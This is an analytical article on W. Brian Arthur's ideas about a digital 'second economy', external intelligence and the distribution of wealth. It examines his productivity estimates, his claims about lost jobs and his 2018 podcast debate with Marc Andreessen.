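# W. Brian Arthur's interviews and talks on AI, autonomy and the future of work

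## 2011: Arthur's argument that a second, digital economy was forming

W. Brian Arthur is an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. In 2011 he argued that digital business processes were forming a "second economy" that runs without people, underneath the physical economy of goods, shops and offices. He has returned to the idea many times since in essays, talks and interviews, including his remarks on generative AI in March 2025. He repeatedly asks what happens to jobs when machines take over sensing and deciding, and how people then get a share of what the economy produces.

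Arthur has degrees in electrical engineering, operations research, mathematics and economics, and held a chair at Stanford from 1983 to 1996, according to his Santa Fe Institute profile, *W. Brian Arthur*. He recalled in *Does Technology Evolve?* that he won the chair as a demographer, an expert on human fertility in poor countries. His reputation among economists, however, rests on his work on increasing returns, a market pattern in which whatever gets ahead tends to get further ahead. For example, if two incompatible products compete and each becomes more useful as more people own it, a small early lead, perhaps due to luck, can attract more buyers and keep growing until one product has the market. In 1988 Arthur ran the Santa Fe Institute's first research programme, which set out to build an economics of people who explore and react to one another, rather than of perfectly rational actors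 in equilibrium.

In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), Arthur argued that new technologies are combinations of older ones, and that a few of them become building blocks for later ones. He also argued that an economy emerges from its technologies and is more than a container for them. This second claim explains much of what he wrote in 2011, when he was a visiting researcher at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), the former Xerox laboratory.

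### Airports, freight and a nervous system

Arthur's written argument, *The second economy* (Arthur, 2011), appeared in October 2011 in McKinsey Quarterly, the consulting firm's business journal. He began with the American railroads, which he credited with making the US economy the largest in the world by 1890, when in 1850 it had been not much bigger than Italy's. The railroads linked east and west, made economies of scale possible and stimulated the steel industry. He thought a body of technology transforms the economy like this every sixty years or so, slowly enough that hardly anyone notices. Information technology was ready to do it again, though genetics and nanotechnology were not yet. The change he had in mind was the movement of ordinary business processes from people to machines, which was less visible than personal computers, social media or online shopping.

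Arthur's main example was airport check-in. Twenty years earlier, a passenger handed a paper ticket to a clerk, who checked them in. By 2011, the passenger put a card into a machine and had a boarding pass three or four seconds later. In those seconds, computers looked up the flight and the passenger's travel history, seat and lounge access, and checked the name against the US airport security agency's records. They exchanged messages with passport control and with connecting flights. They might also adjust the seating if the aircraft was carrying too much weight at the front or back.

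The second example was freight passing through Rotterdam. People with clipboards used to register each arrival, check the manifest and phone the next destination. Now the shipment passes through a portal that reads its radio tags. The portal's computers exchange data with the shipper, the depots and the suppliers along the route, and reroute the shipment where that helps.

Arthur called the sum of all such processes, each setting off others, the second economy. He described it as "autonomous", the adjective that matters most for his later work, meaning that people may design the system but do not directly run it. This is a modest sense of the word, because it doesn't require machines to choose their own goals, and the check-in system plainly doesn't choose its own. Arthur also called the second economy self-configuring and, increasingly, self-organizing, self-architecting and self-healing.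 Rerouted freight is a fair example of self-configuring, but neither it nor check-in shows a system redesigning itself.

Arthur compared the scale of the second economy to that of the roots beneath an aspen wood, where each acre of trees has about ten miles of connected roots. He also wrote that the Industrial Revolution gave the economy muscles through machine power, and that digital networks were giving it a nervous system, with servers as neurons and communication links as axons and synapses.

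The comparison depends on a definition Arthur took from biology, under which an organism is intelligent if it senses something, changes its internal state and reacts appropriately. A bacterium that swims towards glucose is intelligent in this sense, and so is a jellyfish, which has a net of nerves but no brain. Arthur said he did not mean human or conscious intelligence and had no interest in predicting the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence escapes human control. He still thought the change might be the biggest ever in the economy, and he saw no upper limit to it.

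Even a thermostat meets this definition, so Arthur's argument did not depend on a breakthrough in AI. In 2011 it needed only the databases, sensors and networks that businesses had already installed. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who had worked on self-managing computer systems at IBM, read the essay that December and suggested a closer comparison with the autonomic nervous system, which keeps the heart beating and the lungs working without conscious effort. IBM's systems were supposed to configure and repair themselves within policies set by human operators, which is very close to Arthur's division of labour between the people who design the systems and the machines that run them.

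### How large the second economy was supposed to be

Arthur presented the thesis in a talk before he published it. Ken (2011), a product marketing blogger, wrote in *Aspen Trees or Jellyfish, it's All Digital Economy at PARCForum* on 5 August 2011 that he had heard Arthur speak at PARC "yesterday", so the talk took place on 4 August. Arthur used both the boarding pass and the aspen roots in it. A 65-minute video that the Santa Fe Institute later linked to is very probably a recording of this talk. The institute gave no date for the recording, but Worth's *Digitized decision making and the hidden second economy* identifies it as a PARC Forum video, and the institute's *Digitization creating a 'vast, automatic, invisible' second economy* (2011) already linked to it on 22 December of that year.

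Ken liked the metaphors but complained that Arthur had credited digitization with 100% of current economic growth and had quoted his own statistics without showing the model behind them. A sidebar in the October essay does show a calculation, which Arthur called "a very rough estimate".

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, had grown in the United States by about 2.5 to 3% a year since 1995. Arthur cited studies, which he called pretty good but did not name, that attributed 65 to 100% of that growth to digitization. He therefore assumed that the second economy would raise productivity by about 2.4% a year over the long term. With a constant labour force, output grows at the same rate as productivity, and an economy growing at 2.4% a year doubles in about 30 years. He concluded that by 2025 the second economy would be as large as the physical economy had been in 1995.

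If *P* is the size of the physical economy in 1995 and *g* is the yearly growth due to digitization, the second economy's size after *t* years is *P* × ((1 + *g*)^*t* − 1). It equals *P* once (1 + *g*)^*t* reaches 2, which takes ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, or 29 years at 2.4%. The date of 2025 is less precise than it looks, because Arthur's lowest figures (65% of 2.5%) give about 2038 and his highest (100% of 3%) give about 2018.

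The calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that the physical economy stays at its 1995 size. If other causes of growth multiply the output of both economies equally, this assumption doesn't affect the year in which the two are equal. The second assumption, that everything digitization adds to output counts as the size of the second economy, is harder to accept. Arthur himself wrote that the second economy produces nothing tangible. Yet if better software lets an airline fly more passengers with the same staff, his method counts the extra flights, including the aircraft seats, as part of the second economy. He estimated the contribution of digital technology to output since 1995. That is useful to know, but it differs from the value of what the servers and software themselves produce, and his phrase "another American economy anchored off San Francisco" makes the two easy to confuse.

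Arthur's starting range for productivity growth was sound. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2019), the US government's source for such figures, reported growth of 2.9% a year for 1995–2000 and 2.8% for 2000–07. But the boom was ending as he wrote. The Bureau's *Figure 1. Labor productivity growth* shows 0.0% growth in 2011, no more than 1.4% in any year through 2018, and an average of 0.8% over those eight years, a third of what Arthur had assumed from digitization alone.

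Growth picked up afterwards, averaging 2.2% a year for 2019–25, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). That average includes a large swing during the pandemic. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2025) shows a rise of 5.3% in 2020, when hours worked fell faster than output, and a fall of 1.5% in 2022. The latest reading, from the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*, is a rise of 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

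Compounding the bureau's figures over the whole stretch from 1995 to 2025 gives about 2.1% a year, and only about 1.5% a year from 2010 on. So growth from *all* causes fell short of the 2.4% that Arthur credited to one of them, and by 2025 American output per hour had not quite doubled. Applying his method to the growth that actually occurred moves the date back:

| Growth credited to digitization | Years to double | Second economy equals physical economy |
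|---|---|---|
| Arthur's high end: 100% of 3% | 23 | 2018 |
| Arthur's assumption: 2.4% | 29 | 2024 (he rounded to 2025) |
| Arthur's low end: 65% of 2.5% | 43 | 2038 |
| Actual growth, all of it: 100% of 2.1% | 33 | 2028 |
| Actual growth, low share: 65% of 2.1% | 51 | 2046 |

Arthur noted that some economists think the standard measures understate what information technology contributes, and he wrote that disputing the precise figures "misses the point", which was that the second economy is no small add-on. He also ended the sidebar with a vaguer date than 2025, predicting that the second economy would overtake the physical one in two to three decades. A delay of several years does not refute such a loose claim. The eight poor years are harder to reconcile with his account of jobs, because it relied on the same 2.4%.

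### Jobs that would not come back

Arthur reasoned that if productivity rises by 2.4% in a year, either the same number of people produce 2.4% more or 2.4% fewer people produce the same amount. He thought both were happening. But his estimate of the second economy's size assumed that the labour force stayed constant and the whole gain went into extra output. To the extent that the gain instead reduces the hours worked, output grows more slowly and the second economy, by his measure, stays smaller.

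Arthur had no doubt that the second economy was eliminating jobs. Airlines needed fewer desk staff, though someone still had to lift the luggage onto the belt. There were fewer paralegals, draftsmen, telephone operators, typists and bookkeepers than before. Police, teachers and doctors remained because their work requires human judgment and contact. Arthur called the loss of jobs to the second economy the primary cause of all the downsizing since the mid-1990s, and believed it was far larger than the much more publicized loss of jobs to India and China. He said the lost jobs were "not to reappear" and was not surprised that the United States was still struggling with joblessness after the recession of 2008–09.

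The essay gives no employment figures to support these strong claims. It does not separate the effects of digitization from those of offshoring or the recession. If machines were displacing office workers fast enough to explain the joblessness of 2011, one would expect output per hour to climb quickly, since fewer people would be doing the same work. It barely rose in the years that followed. Weak demand would fit those years at least as well.

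Arthur's historical argument is better. Mechanization eliminated most farm jobs, and people moved into factories; it then reduced factory jobs, and they moved into services. Arthur argued that business processes in services were now being automated too, and he could not see another sector that would take people in. He called white-collar process work the "last repository of jobs". But the permanent loss of typists' jobs does not determine how many jobs there will be in total, because new demand could create new kinds of work, as it had each time before. Interviewers later raised this objection with Arthur, who had left the possibility open in 2011.

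Arthur argued that the second economy would go on producing wealth "no matter what we do", but that many people might not have full access to it if jobs grew scarce, because the West had for centuries distributed wealth mainly through jobs. The main challenge was therefore shifting from producing prosperity to distributing it, an idea he expanded in 2017 into that of a distributive era. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that workers received 52.9% of output as compensation in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. This is consistent with Arthur's argument, though a falling share does not by itself show that digitization is the cause.

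Arthur saw a forerunner in John Maynard Keynes, whose 1930 essay "Economic possibilities for our grandchildren" predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. Keynes also warned of technological unemployment, his term for jobs being lost to machines faster than new uses for labour are found. Arthur thought both predictions had held up surprisingly well, though the means would have puzzled Keynes. Keynes might have pictured robots replacing factory workers one at a time, but the automation that arrived was collective and spread over a network that no one sees.

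Arthur expected the system to adjust but admitted that he could not say how. Some new part of the economy might generate a whole new set of jobs. Short working weeks and long holidays might spread the existing work among more people. Governments might have to subsidize job creation. Or the very idea of a job, and of being productive, might change over two or three decades. He did not say which of these he thought most likely or estimate what any of them would cost. A new sector or a subsidy would still distribute income to most people through wages, whereas a changed idea of a job might require another way to distribute it, and the 2011 essay does not propose one.

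## 2017: external intelligence and the turn to distribution

In October 2017 Arthur returned to the sharing of wealth in a second essay for McKinsey Quarterly, *Where is technology taking the economy?* (Arthur, 2017). It opens at Oslo Airport, where he had checked in for a flight a year earlier without meeting anyone. One machine issued his boarding pass, another printed a luggage tag, and a screen showed him where to put the bag. In 2011 he had noted that someone still had to lift the luggage onto the belt. In Oslo the passenger did the lifting, so that part of the clerk's work had passed to the customer rather than to a computer.

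Arthur asked whether the digital revolution was slowing down. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thought it had peaked in the dot-com boom of the 1990s, and weak productivity growth after 2010 fitted that view. Arthur answered that the revolution takes on a new character about every twenty years and had just done so again, with machines gaining a kind of intelligence that businesses used to find only in their workers. He expected this to make jobs scarce, which would force politics to shift its focus from producing goods to distributing them.

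### Chips, networks and sensors

The first phase, in the 1970s and 1980s, brought integrated circuits, which put processors and memory on tiny chips. Engineers could design on a computer, managers could follow their stock in real time, and geologists could work out the odds of finding oil. In the 1990s and 2000s, networks joined the computers together, and the second economy appeared. Distance also began to matter less, so an architecture firm in Seattle could design a tower and leave the detailed drawings to cheaper workers in Budapest. Arthur called modern globalization "very much the result of connecting computers", although cheap shipping and trade agreements surely played a large part too. He now traced offshoring and automation to the same networks.

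The third phase began around 2010 with cheap sensors for light, pressure, motion, blood chemistry and much else. The sensors produced masses of data, and engineers developed algorithms to recognize things in the data and act on them. This sequence fits driverless cars, which have to detect roads and pedestrians, better than it fits machine translation, which learns from human-written text rather than sensor data.

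Arthur said that machine intelligence had come, to people's surprise, from statistical programs that formed associations after engineers gave them huge numbers of examples. People had expected it to come from symbolic logic, with programmers writing down the rules of grammar, for example, and then all the exceptions. The statistical programs associated one pattern of pixels with "cat" and another with a particular actress's face, or silent lip movements with certain spoken words. In a bank, they associated one customer profile with issuing a $1.2 million mortgage and another with doing nothing. Each program worked only in its own domain, so one that could read lips could not recognize faces.

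Arthur calls this ability associative intelligence. He was also surprised that computers had it at all, since people had thought that only humans could make such associations. He did not think the programs understood anything or reasoned their way to an answer, and his argument about jobs doesn't depend on their doing either. A bank deciding whether to lend cares much more about the accuracy of the answer than about how the program reached it.

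### Intelligence outside the worker

Arthur kept his 2011 definition of intelligence as sensing a situation and acting appropriately. He added that intelligence used to be internal, in the brains of human workers, but was becoming external, in the algorithms and machines of the virtual economy.

Arthur used the term "external intelligence" for two different things. The first is the behaviour of a whole network, which he had described in 2011 as a nervous system. In his example, driverless cars exchange signals with one another, with road markers and with traffic lights, and sensible traffic flow emerges without central control. The second is a "library" of intelligent functions that any business can draw on. The library matters more for jobs because a trained algorithm, unlike an employee, can do the same task for a thousand firms at once.

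In a blog post about the new essay, Wladawsky-Berger pointed out that the writer Kevin Kelly had foreseen something similar in 2014. Kelly expected AI to become a cheap utility like electricity, running behind everything and hardly noticed until it fails.

Arthur used the printing press as a precedent for external intelligence. Before printing, manuscripts in monasteries held much of Europe's information. In the 15th and 16th centuries, printing made that information external, so lay readers could study, share and build on it. He wrote that scholars agree this greatly sped up the Renaissance, the Reformation and the rise of science. Arthur argued that intelligence is more powerful than information alone because it puts information to use, so he saw no reason to expect external intelligence to have a smaller effect.

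The comparison with printing makes a very large change plausible but does not show that one will happen. Printing took work from scribes, but it left the use of information to readers, who became more capable and probably more valuable as workers. If Arthur is right that external intelligence takes over the use of information as well, printing is a poor guide to what will happen to people whose skills now exist in machines.

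Arthur's business example came from a visit to a financial technology company in China, which had developed a phone app for borrowing money while shopping. The customer speaks, and one set of algorithms identifies the voice. A second set looks up the customer's bank accounts, credit history and social media profile. A third weighs the results, and a loan offer appears on the phone within seconds. Arthur stressed that the company had combined existing pieces, which fits his 2009 argument that new technologies combine older ones. He expected whole industries to rebuild themselves from such pieces and to "cease to exist in their current form".

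The app illustrates combination very well, but it is weaker evidence of lost jobs. Arthur gave no figures for the company's staff, lending or bad debts. He described the task as one that humans used to do, but a bank would hardly have paid an officer to assess a small loan at a shop counter, so some of this lending was probably new business.

### The Keynes point

Arthur wrote that economists agreed digital technology was eliminating jobs but disagreed about whether new jobs would replace them. The usual argument that they will is based on history, such as how cars put blacksmiths out of business but created work in car factories and road building. Arthur wrote, "I am not convinced," and offered two precedents of his own.

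The first came from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, who had pointed out that cars also displaced horses, and nobody employed the horses again. The second was offshoring, which had removed whole industries that nothing replaced. Arthur described the move of jobs into the virtual economy as another kind of offshoring, to a virtual country instead of a foreign one.

Neither precedent is conclusive. Workers, unlike horses, can retrain or start businesses. Towns that lost a factory to offshoring may never have recovered, but other places can add jobs while those towns decline. In its income report for 2016, the U.S. Census Bureau counted 2.2 million more full-time, year-round workers than in 2015. Arthur could answer that he had defined technological unemployment broadly, to include people pushed into part-time, badly paid or gig work. The same report gives him some support, because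 the median earnings of full-time workers did not rise measurably that year, for men or for women. One year of data is too little to decide the question, but it shows that his claim has to rest more on the quality of jobs than on their number.

Arthur believed that the economy had already reached what he called the Keynes point, where there is enough for everyone but jobs, the means of getting a share, might be scarce. He credited Keynes with predicting this state by about 2030, but the combination of plenty and a lasting shortage of jobs is more Arthur's idea than Keynes's. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) described technological unemployment as a disease of his own time and "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected that a century later people would have ample leisure, with most working about 15 hours a week.

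To show that there was enough income, Arthur divided the total for US households, which he put at $8.495 trillion, by 116 million households. The result is about $73,000 each, "enough for a decent middle-class life". The division is correct. He gave no source, but the inputs appear to be official survey averages for 2009–13, when 115.6 million households had a mean income of $73,487, a total of $8.496 trillion.

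Newer data would have strengthened his case. The U.S. Census Bureau reported 126.2 million households for 2016 with a mean income of $83,143, or about $10.5 trillion in total. An equal division would have given the median household, which had $59,039, about 41% more income. It would also have raised the incomes of the roughly 60% of households that had less than $75,000.

Equal division leaves out a good deal, however:

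- The Census figures are incomes before tax. Part of the $83,143 already pays for schools, roads and pensions, and a household could not spend it a second time.
- The figures also omit capital gains and benefits in kind such as food assistance and subsidized housing, so in this respect they understate what there is to share.
- A person living alone and a family of five would receive the same amount.
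- The total comes from people who work and invest for unequal rewards. If everyone received the same whatever they did, they might well produce less.

The omissions weaken Arthur's point only slightly, because he was illustrating abundance and did not propose equal shares. The timing is a more serious problem. His $73,000 is worth about $75,000 in 2016 prices, and the bureau's series shows that mean household income passed that level in 1998. By his standard, the United States already produced enough for everyone during the dot-com boom, more than a decade before the sensors and algorithms of his third phase. The figure therefore cannot show that a new era had begun. Only the other half of the definition, the growing scarcity of jobs, could show that, and the essay offers little evidence for it.

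Incomes have kept rising since. Median household income reached $87,460 in 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). *U.S. Median Household Income Hits Record $87,460 as Child Poverty Falls* (2026) reports that this was a record even after inflation and that the official poverty rate fell to 10.2%. A broader poverty measure, which counts taxes, medical costs and benefits in kind, stayed at about 13%. Contreras (2026), in *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground*, stressed that the gains were uneven. When one person in ten is officially poor in a country this rich, the country does have a distribution problem, whether or not machines caused it.

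### What Arthur expected of politics

Arthur called the period after the Keynes point the distributive era and expected three consequences. The first was that governments would judge policies by whether they give people jobs or access to goods, and would value growth only as far as it does the same. He thought this had already begun, since supporters of unpopular activities such as fracking were defending them by pointing to the jobs they created. Politicians have long defended projects this way, though, and Arthur did not say how to recognize the change.

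The second is that free-market philosophy will lose support. Economic theory, as he summarized it, claims that a freed market wastes no resources under a long list of conditions, and that everyone ends up better off only if the winners compensate the losers. When a government deregulates airlines, for instance, the carriers with big hubs would have to compensate small airlines and people in remote places. Arthur thought the first claim holds only roughly in practice, because firms that get ahead lock in their advantage, an effect he had studied earlier as increasing returns. Winners in the United States and Britain had rarely compensated anyone. Losers used to be able to find other work, but he thought they no longer could.

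This is a good argument against free markets *without* compensation. It does not rule out keeping the markets and compensating the losers, which is close to what Arthur expected. He predicted that once things settled, parties would offer a "Scandinavian solution", in which capitalists guide production and governments attend to who gets what. He thought Europe would find this easier than the United States, which had never valued distribution over efficiency.

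The third consequence is that politics will matter more than economics. Producing more goods is a problem for economists and engineers, but deciding who gets them is a political problem. Writing a year after the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election, Arthur attributed the anger of the time about immigration, inequality and elites to workers losing access to the economy as digital processes replaced them. He expected a long period of experiments and populist parties until societies settled the question of access. He did not try to separate the effect of digital technology on voters from that of offshoring or the recession, so he did not establish that machines caused the upheaval.

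His remedies were much more definite than in 2011. Virtual services such as email cost almost nothing, so people would mainly need access to physical goods and personal services. Jobs requiring empathy, such as kindergarten teaching and social work, would remain. There would be fewer jobs, many of them shared, and working weeks would be shorter. Communities would pay for what is now voluntary work, such as looking after the elderly or mentoring the young. He also said that "we will almost certainly have a basic income", a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

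Arthur did not say how large the payment would be or who would pay for it. Giving $10,000 a year to each of the roughly 246 million Americans aged 16 or over in 2009–13 would have cost about $2.5 trillion, or 29% of the household income in his calculation, before taxes recovered any of it. The economy could in principle have supported such a transfer, but it would have required political agreement in a country that had rarely compensated people who lost out from trade.

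He also worried about where people would find meaning if jobs grew scarce, about privacy, and about dependence on a multitude of digital assistants that hold too much information about their users. He took comfort from British history. In the 1850s, the Industrial Revolution had multiplied output, but children worked 12-hour shifts and tuberculosis was widespread in the tenements. Reformers, doctors, nurses, lawyers and suffragists eventually brought about better laws and housing. By his own estimate that took 30 to 50 years, or arguably a century or more, so similar reforms could come too late for people who lose their jobs early.

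### An economy with no GDP

Arthur argued in a sidebar that productivity and GDP were growing slowly despite the deep digital revolution because of flaws in how they were measured. GDP adds up goods and services at their prices. Email benefits its users but has no price, so GDP falls when email replaces letters. Productivity, which he defined here as GDP per worker, falls too.

He then imagined an economy in which autonomous processes provide everything for free, from food and morning coffee to news and entertainment. Nobody has a job or a wage, and GDP is zero although everyone has all they need. Arthur said we are heading towards such an economy.

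The example proves that GDP is not a measure of well-being, since one can be zero while the other is high. It also shows how free services can bring benefits that the statistics miss. (He was wrong to say that productivity would be zero as well. With no workers, GDP per worker is zero divided by zero, which has no value.)

The replacement of paid services by free ones does not explain the slow growth of the 2010s. Suppose 100 workers each produce $1 of output, and email replaces five postal workers. GDP falls from $100 to $95. If the five find no other work, 95 workers now produce $95, and output per worker is unchanged. Output per worker falls only if the five move to jobs where they produce less. People who no longer buy stamps can also spend the money on something else, which adds to GDP. Arthur acknowledged some offsets but still concluded that free services bias GDP downward. That may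 be true, but he did not estimate whether the bias is large enough to hide a revolution.

The change of measure is also awkward for Arthur because in 2011 he calculated the size of the second economy from productivity growth alone. After six years in which productivity hardly grew, he called such measures "inappropriate" for an increasingly autonomous economy. In 2011 he already knew of doubts about the statistics, but he did not let them affect his calculation.

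The imaginary economy also fits poorly with the rest of the essay. If everything is free, nobody needs a job or a basic income to get a share, and the problem of distribution disappears. The problem returns if the machines need scarce land, energy or metals, because their owners can charge for them, but then there are prices again and GDP is no longer zero.

### What had changed since 2011

Arthur had already called distribution "the main problem" near the end of the 2011 essay. In 2017 he made it his central topic and attributed it to a different cause.

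| | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology behind the change | Networks that link business processes | Algorithms that learn associations from data |
| Main historical comparison | Railroads and steam power | The printing press |
| Work that stays with people | Work needing judgment or human contact | Work needing empathy |
| Offshoring | A smaller, separate cause of job losses | A product of computer networks, and a precedent for jobs lost for good |
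| Productivity growth | The measure of the second economy's size | A poor guide to a digital economy |
| Sharing output | A closing worry, with four possible adjustments | The main problem of a new era, with a basic income almost certain |

Arthur's change of view about which work stays with people matters most for the argument. In 2011 he thought doctors were safe because their work requires judgment. In 2017 he wrote of the "externalization of human thinking and judgment" and counted radiologists among the workers algorithms were replacing. This gives him an answer to the objection that new kinds of work will appear. If machines can supply judgment, they may be able to do much of that work too. Arthur did expect entirely new industries, so he must have thought they would employ few people, though he didn't say so.

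In McKinsey Quarterly (2017), the editors summarized his conclusion more mildly, saying that distribution was growing in importance, whereas he had written that production now mattered less. In the same issue Matthew Taylor, chief executive of the Royal Society of Arts in London, discussed how to avoid "technological determinism", the belief that technology dictates how a society develops. Arthur's account of jobs comes close to this belief, although in his account of Victorian reform people decided what to do about the machines.

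Arthur later presented the two essays as a single line of thought in *The Autonomous Economy*, a page on his website. The page quotes the 2011 essay as describing "a second economy—an autonomous one". In the essay itself, "autonomous" was the last in a list of five adjectives.

Arthur presented the argument in a free talk at the PARC Forum in Palo Alto on 7 June 2018. The announcement, PARC's *Where is the Digital Revolution Taking Us?* (2018), repeats the essay's claims about external intelligence and distribution, partly word for word, but does not mention jobs. It adds questions about how long the revolution will last and how it compares with earlier ones, and a prediction that companies that help industries harness external intelligence will thrive over the next few decades.

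## 2018 to 2021: the claim about jobs under questioning

Arthur faced the fullest recorded challenge to his claim about jobs three weeks before the 2018 PARC talk, on the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Sonal Chokshi hosted the episode, *Network Effects, Origin Stories, and the Evolution of Tech* (Arthur, Andreessen and Chokshi, 2018), with Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, as co-host. They talked for about an hour, mostly about increasing returns and the origins of inventions.

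Arthur repeated his examples of the airport check-in and the aspen roots. He said he should have called the second economy the virtual economy or, better still, the autonomous economy, because its machines deal with one another without people knowing. Chokshi asked what this meant for jobs, since new technology had so often created previously unheard-of work, such as managing social media. Arthur answered with the Keynes point, comparing the economy's output to a full trough and people to piggies who needed wages to get their share.

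### Andreessen's objections

Andreessen replied that human wants have no limit, an argument he credited to the economist Milton Friedman. One generation's luxuries, such as air conditioning and mobile phones, become the next generation's necessities, and somebody has to supply them. Nobody can predict what people will want. Andreessen attributed to Friedman a thought experiment in which seeing a psychiatrist becomes a basic right and half the population works as psychiatrists to the other half.

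He also thought Keynes had overlooked that fast productivity growth makes people richer, expands industries and leads founders to start companies, which creates jobs serving new wants. He pointed out that US unemployment had just dropped below 4% while productivity growth was low, and he saw no sign in these figures of an unprecedented disruption by technology.

Andreessen was unfair to Keynes, whose forecast of much higher living standards rested on productivity growth. Keynes also considered unlimited wants in the same essay. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have, which an economy can satisfy, from the desire to be better off than others, which it may never satisfy. Arthur could have used this distinction but didn't.

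Andreessen's point about the figures is much stronger, and he was right that productivity had barely grown since 2011. But the figures don't support his other argument, that fast productivity growth creates jobs, because 2018 combined many jobs with slow productivity growth. They show that a great displacement of workers had not yet happened, but they don't show that one would be harmless.

### The lag

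Arthur said he would both agree and disagree. He expected "plenty of new jobs" and was happy with the idea of a nation of therapists. But he said there is often "a big lag" between an industry being hollowed out and something replacing it.

As evidence, Arthur cited offshoring, saying that telecommunications had let Western companies track factories and stocks in China in real time, and that workers in the middle of America and in Britain had lost their jobs. In 2011 he had called the losses to digital processes far larger than those to India and China, but when Andreessen challenged him on losses to technology, he mainly described losses to other countries. Chokshi mentioned soon afterwards that relatives of hers in India belonged to a growing middle class. Offshoring is a poor guide to how automation affects the world's workers, because a job that moves abroad still pays somebody a wage,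 while a job that moves to a server does not.

Arthur then returned to his 2017 example of Britain in the 1850s, where industry boomed while many workers lived in misery. He now said it took about 30 to 60 years for workers to get safe conditions and a decent share of the wealth.

The example does not fit the argument. Victorian factories had so much work that they employed children. Safety, better pay and better housing came late, and Arthur had credited reformers with much of the improvement. His 30 to 60 years is therefore an estimate of how long it took to share wealth with people who already had jobs, and is little help in estimating how long a laid-off worker waits for a new industry. The handloom weavers, whose trade the power loom had destroyed by the middle of the century, would have been a better example. Later in the conversation Arthur mentioned a much quicker recovery in Finland,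 which lost its role as a broker between East and West around 1990 and, in his words, "invented their way out of that" with Nokia and other companies.

Even so, a lag is a reasonable answer to the argument from unlimited wants. Even if people always want new things, it can take decades for companies to discover what those things are and for workers to learn to supply them. A machinist who loses a job at 50 gains little from an industry that starts hiring 20 years later. A lag also answers the argument that productivity growth creates jobs, because the extra income may arrive long before the extra work.

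A lag before new jobs replace old ones does not explain an unemployment rate below 4%, because many people should be out of work during the lag. Arthur had dated the losses from the mid-1990s. If replacements took 30 to 60 years, they would have arrived between about 2025 and 2055, and the United States should still have been short of jobs in 2018. Either the replacements came much faster, or digital processes had displaced fewer people than he thought.

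Arthur could have replied that the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and that the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job was still lower than in 2000. He could also have repeated his 2017 point that many people had been pushed into part-time or badly paid work. He made none of these points in the podcast, and Andreessen did not press him. A lag without a stated length is also hard to test, because it can be said to continue through any bad year until a good one arrives.

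### How far Arthur had moved

In a 2011 essay, Arthur wrote that the lost jobs were "not to reappear". In a second essay, in 2017, he was "not convinced" that new jobs would replace them. Seven months later, in May 2018, he told Andreessen that he certainly agreed there would be whole new categories of jobs.

Arthur's 2011 statement is compatible with this, since the first essay had left room for a new sector. His 2017 doubt is harder to reconcile with it, because that doubt was about replacement. Arthur did not say that he had changed his mind. He may have been more agreeable in conversation than in writing, but the concession is large.

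Arthur's own 2017 essay contains a better reply, which is that machines able to supply judgment might do much of the new work too. Unlimited wants guarantee a demand for goods and services, but not that people will produce them. Friedman's psychiatrists are a convenient example for Andreessen because patients may insist on a human being, and they would also fit Arthur's list of jobs that survive because they need empathy. Neither man discussed how much future demand will be for work like psychiatry, though the case for a lasting shortage of jobs depends on it.

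### Whether a distributive era needs lasting job losses

If the job losses are temporary, the distributive era is a transition, though it could still be a very hard one, since 30 years is most of a working life. A transition calls for different remedies, such as unemployment pay, retraining and help with moving house, which can shrink again once the new jobs arrive. The permanent changes Arthur expected in 2017, with fewer jobs, shorter working weeks and a basic income for everyone, are harder to justify on the basis of temporary losses.

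The lag also brings Arthur closer to Keynes, who thought technological unemployment was temporary and attributed the troubles of 1930 to "the growing-pains of over-rapid changes". The technology publisher O'Reilly has quoted this passage against modern pessimists about automation.

The Victorian example suggests a version of the distributive era that needs no job losses. People can have work and still get very little of what the economy produces. Their share then depends on wages, bargaining power and law, and Arthur is right that who gets what is a political question. But his claim that the era is new becomes much weaker, because if distribution was also the great problem in Victorian Britain, digital technology did not create it. Victorian Britain was nowhere near the Keynes point, since it was too poor to give everyone a comfortable life and had work even for children.

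### Who will own machine intelligence

The shares people get also depend on who owns the machines. In 2017 Arthur wrote that the components of external intelligence tend to slide into the public domain. When Chokshi asked him in the podcast how companies could compete if everybody had the same building blocks, Arthur said it was a matter of timing. A bank that automates its mortgage business early gets an advantage, but the advantage "can be rapidly commoditized", meaning its rivals soon offer the same thing.

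This sounds odd coming from Arthur, who is known for his theory of increasing returns. Earlier in the same conversation, he had used the theory to explain how VHS video recorders beat Betamax, which he considered the better machine, and how Google locked in the search market. When Andreessen quoted the investor Peter Thiel's view that every product ends up as either a monopoly or a commodity, Arthur thought it "basically on target", with exceptions such as airlines.

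The two positions are compatible if they apply to different companies. A bank can buy or copy algorithms, and so can its competitors. The company that makes the algorithms may enjoy increasing returns, because more users bring more data, which improves the product. Arthur was talking about the bank and did not say what would happen to the makers, although he said that lock-in usually lasts only until the next technology arrives.

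The subject came up again in June 2019, when Arthur appeared on Exponential View, the podcast of the technology writer Azeem Azhar. According to the show notes, they discussed whether AI decision-making could be publicly available outside the "proprietary enclaves of Silicon Valley monopolies", and how to govern a digital economy with dominant companies. The notes don't include his answers.

By late 2026 the idea could be tested fairly, because developers had released many strong open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted, for each major open model, the days since a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many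 tests into one index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

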